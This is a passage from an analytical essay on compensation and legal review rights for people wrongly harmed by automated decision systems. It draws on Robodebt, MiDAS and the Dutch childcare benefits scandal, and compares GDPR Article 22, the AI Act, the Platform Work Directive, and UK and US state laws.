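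Accused claimants challenged the system in federal court in 2015, and the state's auditor general reported on it the following year. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to reverse certain fraud findings, refund the money collected under them, and stop using the automated functions without human review. Requiring human review was a weak remedy on its own, because many of the fraud findings that people had helped make were also false.

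Compensation took longer. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people could claim damages from state agencies that violated their constitutional rights. In January 2023, about ten years after MiDAS began, the state settled the class action for US$20 million, much less than the system had brought in.

### From fixed rules to trained models

Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that people had written, and the Dutch authority combined a harsh rule with a fairly simple risk model. The three cases therefore cannot show how often a modern AI system makes mistakes, but they are better evidence of what happens after one. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called Robodebt "extremely rigid" because its coded rules stayed in place until people changed them. A trained model will also keep repeating a learned mistake until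 someone retrains or withdraws it.

Modern AI can make it harder to find the people affected. Australian officials could look for every debt that relied on averaging, but when a model combines hundreds of factors, the decisions it got wrong may have no such feature in common. The organisation would then have to correct the model, rerun the old cases and see which results change.

Suppose the benefits agency does this, and the corrected model grants 700 of the 3,000 refused applications, 450 of which come from eligible people. The reviewers examine those 700 and overturn 360 wrongful refusals, but also 25 rightful ones. This is much better than waiting for appeals, but it misses another 150 eligible people because the corrected model still refuses them. The agency can also make the comparison only if it has kept the original data and the old version of the model. If it had used a language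 model, the same file might produce a different answer on each run, so staff would have to run each case several times to separate the effect of the correction from chance.

### Proof of cause and losses beyond money

Suppose the cleaner lost her flat after the refusal but owed a month's rent before it. If she has to prove that she would otherwise have kept the flat, her claim may well fail. The Robodebt settlement uses an easier test. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), people claiming for financial loss or personal injury must show that the debt more likely than not "materially contributed" to their loss, but not that it was the only cause.

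Even so, a claim for psychiatric illness needs support from a medical practitioner. One claimant objected that the scheme required proof from a time when people in severe hardship often could not afford medical help or keep records. The criticism is fair, and Robodebt's fixed payments only partly address it. People from whom the government took money can receive A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who never paid, or who owed at least as much as they paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them.

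In the Netherlands, the approach to proof may have considerably affected how much people were paid. Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a record of written questions and answers in the lower house, gives average payments of €72,937 and €26,000 for two routes to additional compensation. Different approaches to causation explain part of the gap, but people with larger losses may also have chosen one route more often. In March 2026, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) set out a simpler scheme, with two routes that share one set of flat rates and an individual calculation for complex losses.

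Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering Robodebt caused, and he accepted that there were many documented deaths connected to the debts. The settlement lets people close to someone who died claim for a resulting psychiatric illness. They must prove the relationship, the illness and the debt's contribution to the death. Because the fund is finite, the settlement caps payments for psychiatric illness at A$50,000.

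An apology and an honest account of what happened may matter as much as payment to some families. The Dutch finance ministry's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* lists both recognition of the injustice and payment among the aims of the recovery operation. Australia's prime minister apologised in 2020, but the government admitted no liability in the 2026 settlement. When someone could lose a home, speed matters more than an apology or an explanation, and an interim payment in the first month could have kept the cleaner in her flat.

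### Vendors and deadlines

Organisations often make decisions with systems they bought from someone else. At the benefits agency, managers might blame the vendor's model, the vendor might blame the tax data, and the tax office might say its records were correct for the year they covered. The cleaner cannot be expected to find out which of them is right.

In two cases described by Chatham House, much of the duty fell on the organisation that used the system. In 2020 an English court found that police in South Wales had not done enough to check whether facial recognition software from a private company was biased, and it did not accept the supplier's commercial confidentiality as an excuse. In Houston, teachers challenged an algorithm that a school district had used to rate them. They could not check the scores, which a private company had calculated. After a federal court refused to dismiss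 the due process claim, the district settled and abandoned the algorithm.

It is simplest for affected people if the deploying organisation pays them first and then recovers its costs from the vendor if the vendor was at fault. Chatham House also wants businesses to be able to hold the suppliers of faulty AI to account. The organisation may be unable to prove where the fault lay without test results and records, so its contract with the vendor should give it access to them. It is less clear who is responsible if the organisation has altered the system or used it for something the developer did not intend.

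Deadlines are another problem, because people may learn of a hidden fault years after it harmed them. In the Michigan case, claimants had six months to give notice of a claim against the state. The state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that this period began when the agency took their money, not when it issued the fraud finding. Two of the three named claimants had therefore given notice in time, but the third was too late.

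Redress schemes set their own deadlines. Registration for the new Robodebt settlement closed in March 2026, though the court accepted late forms until 15 May. In a July 2026 letter, the Dutch Ministry of Finance discussed 286 late claims for additional damage. A scheme with a fixed fund needs an end date so that staff can divide the money, but an agency that knows whom it harmed has less reason to make those people register.

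### Funds, collective actions and orders to stop

When thousands of people have suffered the same wrong, they can sue together, a government can set up a compensation fund, or a court or regulator can stop the system.

| Route and example | What affected people have to do | What they receive | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation fund (Dutch childcare benefits) | Apply, and give evidence for additional losses | At least €30,000 for recognised victims | None by itself |
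| Collective action (Robodebt settlement of 2026) | Register, then choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment | A$1,000 or A$1,750, or an assessed sum | None by itself, since the scheme had already ended |
| Order to stop a system (SyRI, below) | Nothing, once somebody has brought the case | Usually nothing | Ends its use |

A fund with a high flat payment spares people from proving how much they lost, but it will overpay some of them. Dutch senators asked how many parents had received more than they had lost, and the government reported the sums paid but not the number of parents overpaid. In its July letter, the ministry acknowledged that a court ruling and newspaper reports had raised legitimate questions about overcompensation. Some overpayment is reasonable to spare victims another long investigation. A minimum much higher than most people's losses is harder to defend, particularly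 if it attracts so many applications that those with the worst losses wait longer.

People can bring a collective action even if the government is unwilling to set up a fund, and they can share the cost of a lawsuit that few could afford alone. But they do not receive all the money. About a fifth of the 2026 Robodebt settlement is for other costs, with up to A$60 million for administration, A$13.5 million for lawyers and A$35 million for the company that funded the case. The funder had planned to seek A$71.25 million, but Beach did not approve that amount.

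People can also miss out because they do not register. The 2021 settlement paid eligible people without requiring them to register, and about 394,000 were due a share. Only about 125,000 people registered for the 2026 settlement. One objector had predicted that many vulnerable people would not realise they had to register this time. If everyone who registered qualified, the compensation fund would provide an average of roughly A$3,500 each. Any money left over goes back to the government, which caused the harm and would gain if eligible people failed to claim.

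Courts and regulators can also act against the system itself. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, which predicted who might commit benefit or tax fraud and was separate from the childcare model. According to Chatham House, the court found that the law behind SyRI did not adequately protect private life. In the case of the Finnish borrower whose sex and language had counted against him, a tribunal banned the lender from using that method again. Such orders protect people who have never heard of the system, including future applicants, but do not by themselves repay anyone.

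A regulator may go further and require a company to delete a model. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The order barred the company from using such technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Deletion stops a company from still benefiting from a faulty model. But it can also destroy evidence that victims need, so the company should first give a court or regulator a secure copy of the model and the decision records.

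Stopping one system does not remove the pressures that produced it. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better and may help with some systemic harms, but do little about their deeper structural causes. The Royal Commission proposed a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions in government. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, want those who oversee benefits systems to have the power to change, suspend or end them, so that people do not have to wait for a court to act.

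Suspension also has drawbacks. If the benefits agency had to switch off its whole system, officers would need nearly 1,700 hours to decide the 10,000 applications, and eligible people would wait longer for their money. A narrower order could require that, before the agency refuses anyone because a tax record conflicts with their declared income, an officer checks which is right. At ten minutes each, checking the 500 refusals in the earlier search would take about 83 hours, and the other applications could go ahead as before.

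## The rights to review and remedy in current law

The benefits agency could choose to have an officer check every refusal in which a tax record conflicts with the declared income. Whether the cleaner can insist on such a check depends on where she lives, the kind of decision and, under several laws, whether a person took part in making it.

She can usually also appeal under ordinary benefits law, no matter how the agency reached its decision. Rejected job applicants and borrowers often have no such appeal, so the laws on automated decisions matter more to them.

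### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

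The cleaner has no contract with the benefits agency, and someone who needs money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent. The agency would therefore need a law that allows automated refusals, and her right to reach a person would depend on what that law provides.

In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. If the agency had no legal ground for automating refusals, it would therefore have to stop automating them for everyone, including the 540 wrongly refused applicants who never appeal.

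National data protection authorities enforce the article. They can order an organisation to change its practice and can fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although countries may exempt public bodies from fines. Affected people can also go to court and claim compensation, including for distress.

Some GDPR rights apply regardless of how the organisation made its decision. Article 16 lets the cleaner demand that the agency correct her recorded income, and Article 19 normally requires the agency to pass the correction on to everyone who received the old figure. Neither article requires the agency to decide her claim again.

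### The proposal to recast Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two changes. The article would list the cases in which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

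The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the EDPS replied in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026). They want to keep the prohibition and suggest wording it so that a significant decision "shall not be based solely on automated processing" unless an exception applies. They fear that organisations would read a list of permitted cases too broadly. They also want the new law to confirm that individuals can still invoke the right themselves.

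The authorities agree with the Commission that an organisation should not have to give up automating decisions about contracts merely because a person could in theory make them. But they want that point moved from the article to the explanatory recitals, because placing it beside the word "necessary" could lead readers to think that any contract justifies automation.

They also disagree about which methods an organisation has to compare. Under the Commission's recital, it should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The EDPB and EDPS would make it consider methods that involve people as well. For example, a phone company's software might approve contracts in seconds, while an employee would be equally accurate but take a day. The Commission's text would let the company leave the employee out of the comparison, but the authorities' text would require it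 to decide whether she is equally effective, which depends on how much speed matters. If she made more mistakes than the software, the company could automate under either text.

The dispute over contracts is therefore narrower than it looks, and it does not affect public benefits. In the EDPB's press release *Digital Omnibus*, the authorities listed the Article 22 changes among those that need "fine-tuning" but strongly urged lawmakers to reject a new definition of personal data. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, is more critical and describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions.

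Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, seem to have agreed with the critics at first. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a later draft restated in a recital that individuals have the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated processing.

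The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, covers the definition of personal data, scientific research, cookies and data breaches but does not mention Article 22. The drafts suggest that the Council would keep the right in its present form, but the October text may differ. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament has adopted its own position. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a new text, the present Article 22 remains the law.

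### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places oversight duties on organisations. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the benefits agency knew that its tax records were often months old, it would have trouble showing that it met this duty.

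Organisations must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That period would cover the cleaner's appeal, which she won after three months, but not the cases in Australia and Michigan, where the courts ruled years after the first wrong debts.

Neither article entitles the cleaner to a new decision. She could complain to the national authority that supervises the AI market, which can investigate and impose fines. The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, might help her find the error, but she would need another law to get it corrected.

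She also has to wait, because both articles are among the duties that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the agency's. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026).

### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives much fuller rights to a smaller group, people who work through apps such as food delivery and taxi apps. Most of these rights apply to both employees and self-employed workers.

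Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection addresses the fear that kept Polish advisers from correcting profiles. The platform must also evaluate how its systems' decisions affect workers at least every two years.

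Article 11 of the directive covers decisions that an automated system made *or supported*. The worker can ask for an explanation and must receive written reasons for the most serious decisions, including a refusal to pay. If she requests a review, the platform has two weeks to answer in writing. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. The platform must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or ending its use. The GDPR does not link an individual complaint to the repair of the system in this way.

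Member states had to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026. A directive binds governments, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot rely on the directive against a private platform. Data protection authorities supervise the rules on automated systems where those rules concern personal data. Labour authorities and courts also have a role.

### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

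The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. Article 22B keeps strict conditions mainly for significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For most other decisions, an organisation needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about a significant automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

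A British agency could therefore automate the cleaner's refusal if it used only income data, but would face stricter conditions for automating a decision on a disability benefit. She is better protected in one respect than under the EU's GDPR, because Article 22C entitles her to human intervention on request even when the agency relies on a statute, while Article 22 of the GDPR leaves the safeguards to that statute.

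Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. They could require more or less of reviewers, and so change how many people have the right, without a new Act of Parliament. The Information Commissioner enforces the articles, and people can go to court for compensation.

### California's two laws

California's privacy regulations set a compliance date of 1 January 2027 for businesses that already use automated technology in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare. These rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

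Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists three main duties. A business must give notice before it uses the technology, let people opt out, and, on request, explain the technology's logic and how the business uses its output. The business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer. A separate exception covers some hiring decisions. According to an article on Mondaq, it lifts only the opt-out duty, and a business loses it if the tool does not work for its purpose or discriminates unlawfully.

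For people like the cleaner, the appeal is probably more useful than the opt-out, because they have to opt out before they know the result. If the rules covered the benefits agency and 500 of its 10,000 applicants opted out at random, the system would have wrongly refused only about 30 of them. In the earlier example, 60 of the 108 people who appealed had been wrongly refused.

The second law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal from 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. According to National Law Review, the employer may not use an output that this person cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the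 output. If the worker asks, the employer must describe the data about her.

The worker doesn't have to request the check, so it also covers people who would never complain. But the reviewer may corroborate the output using the same data that produced it. In AP's example of a warehouse worker flagged for clocking in late, the time log would confirm that he was late but wouldn't show that he was at the dentist. The law allows but does not require the reviewer to look at other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews. It also gives the worker no right to tell his side before he is dismissed.

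The labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce SB 947, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Once they show that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Placing this burden on the employer helps because workers rarely know how much the system's score counted. However, the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts will have to decide whether a manager who glanced at two other documents relied primarily on the score.

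Another article in the National Law Review criticises the remedies. Workers cannot sue under the law for lost wages or distress, though they can sue on the state's behalf for the civil penalties. A wrongly dismissed worker who earned $3,000 a month and needed three months to find another job would lose $9,000, but the penalty would be $500. A bill in Congress would let workers sue for their actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, but the article describes it as unlikely to advance.

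### Colorado and Connecticut

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaced an earlier state AI law that never took full effect. From 1 January 2027, it covers technology that an organisation uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. If the outcome is adverse, the organisation has 30 days to send the person a plain description of the technology's role. The person can then request certain personal data, correct errors, and ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration.

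Legal 500 notes that the organisation owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". On its face, the phrase concerns what a review costs the business. In *Mathews*, the US Supreme Court also considered cost, but weighed it against what the person stood to lose and the risk of error. Unless Colorado's regulations or courts add those two factors, an organisation could argue that an hour of staff time is too much to spend on a small loan, even if the applicant has a document that settles the matter.

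A court order also limits enforcement. In April 2026 the federal Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against the earlier law. On 27 April the court approved an agreed order that stops Colorado's attorney general from investigating or prosecuting violations of that law or its replacement that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block enforcement. The plaintiff has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations to file that request.

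If Colorado adopts the regulations on 15 January 2027, the plaintiff could wait until 12 February to file, and the court would then need time to decide. A company that ignored a request for review in January would have broken the law, but the attorney general could not act against it. The order does not strike down the statute, so organisations still have to comply.

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, also from 2026, covers automated technology in employment decisions, with requirements beginning in 2027. According to Mondaq, the laws in Colorado and Connecticut may still cover a system even when human review is real and independent, because the test is whether the system's output materially influenced the decision or was a substantial factor in it.

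### The laws compared

The table covers the laws described so far, except Connecticut's.

| Law | What triggers it | Must the person act first? | Who reviews | What can change | Who enforces it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant, solely automated decision | Not for the ban, but yes for a review | Someone at the organisation | The decision | Data protection authorities and courts | May 2018 |
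| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes, for a review | Someone at the organisation | The decision | Information Commissioner and courts | February 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system | No | Trained overseers | The system's output | Market surveillance authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Platform Work Directive | A decision that an automated system took or supported | Yes for a review, but a person must decide on closing accounts | Someone at the platform | The decision and the system | Data protection and labour authorities, courts | National law due by 2 December 2026 |
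| California privacy rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes, by opting out or appealing | A qualified person | The decision, or the use of the technology | State privacy agency and attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based solely or primarily on a system | No | A person the employer directs to corroborate the output | Whether the employer may use the output | Labor commissioner and public prosecutors | 1 July 2027 |
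| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences an adverse decision | Yes | A person, where commercially reasonable | The data and the decision | Attorney general, subject to the court order | 1 January 2027 |

### When adding a person removes the right

Article 22 of the GDPR, its British replacement and California's privacy rules all leave a gap, because they let an affected person ask for human review only if no person was meaningfully involved in the first decision. Merely signing off on the decision does not count as meaningful involvement.

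Lawmakers presumably reasoned that someone does not need human review if a person has already considered their case. This is wrong for the cleaner, because the officer reads her file before the refusal. At that point nobody has told the cleaner that her income is in dispute, so her letter of dismissal is not in the file.

The table shows how much the gap matters in the benefits example. The careful officers review every refusal and catch 40 per cent of the errors, while the intimidated officers are the ones described earlier. Wrongly refused people appeal and win as often as before.

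| First decision | Right to contest | Corrected by officers | Corrected on appeal | Wrongful refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Yes | 0 | 48 | 552 |
| Careful officers | No | 240 | 0 | 360 |
| Careful officers | Yes | 240 | 29 | 331 |
| Intimidated officers | No | 18 | 0 | 582 |
| Intimidated officers | Yes | 18 | 47 | 535 |

An agency that adds careful officers makes far fewer errors than it did with full automation and appeals, even if the change ends the right to contest. An agency that adds weak officers and persuades a regulator that their work is meaningful leaves more people wrongly refused than before. Regulators have to tell these agencies apart, which is difficult without an audit. They would not have to if people could contest decisions in both cases.

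Other laws avoid the gap by applying under different conditions. The Platform Work Directive and the laws in Colorado and Connecticut depend on whether the system supported or influenced the decision. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets borrowers request a review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must give reasons for removing a post whether software or a moderator removed it.

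### One refusal under two laws

Suppose that both the GDPR and Colorado's law applied to the benefits agency, and that national law allowed automated refusals with a right to human intervention. If the system refused the cleaner's claim without an officer's involvement, she would have a right to a review under either law. Under the GDPR, an officer would have to consider her case, and she could send the letter of dismissal. The agency could not use cost as a reason to refuse the review. Under Colorado's law, she would receive a description of the system's role within 30 days and could correct her recorded income. She could also ask for reconsideration, which the agency might refuse as commercially unreasonable.

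Suppose an officer with the full file spends ten minutes on the case, sees the score of 0.44 and the recorded wages, and refuses the claim. Article 22 no longer applies. The cleaner can have the income figure corrected under Article 16, but to get a new decision she needs an ordinary benefits appeal or a fresh application, which might not recover the months of benefits already lost. Colorado's law still applies, because the score influenced the officer. The agency could argue that one human review was enough and a second is not commercially reasonable, though this would be a weak argument if she has sent new evidence. Even so, the attorney general could not act on her complaint for now.

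Colorado's law therefore covers more decisions, while the GDPR imposes a firmer duty for the decisions it covers. The cleaner would be better off under the GDPR if her refusal were fully automated, and under Colorado's law if an officer made it.

### Arguments over the looser rules

People who favour looser rules can cite the evidence that adding a person often makes decisions worse. A ban on automation may lead a lender to employ reviewers mainly to escape the ban, and those reviewers add errors and delay. Taft asks whether human decision-makers will "always do better over time than machines" at the decisions we care about, and for many routine decisions they do not do better now.

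Defenders also argue that the British articles and the Commission's proposal relax only the conditions for automating a decision. The person affected can still demand human intervention afterwards. Cohen and colleagues propose something similar, with machines deciding first and people hearing appeals.

The limit of commercial reasonableness also has a practical defence. An employer that receives 5,000 applications for one post would need more than 830 hours to give each rejected applicant ten minutes of human review. But if applicants had to request a review and 2 per cent did, the reviews would take about 17 hours. A cap on repeated or plainly groundless requests would remove most of the remaining burden without letting employers refuse a first request that comes with evidence.

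Critics argue that the prohibition itself protects people. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. The critics' best argument is that a right to contest helps only those who use it, while a ban protects all 600 of the people wrongly refused, because the organisation must justify automation before it decides anything. AK Europa's objection is strongest where people are least likely to complain, as with workers who fear for their jobs.

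However, the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions does not require an organisation to show that its system is accurate. A law or a contract can justify a system whether it wrongly refuses one eligible applicant in twelve or one in a thousand. To protect people who never appeal, lawmakers would have to require evidence of error rates, as Green proposes. Neither the current Article 22 nor any of the proposed versions does this.
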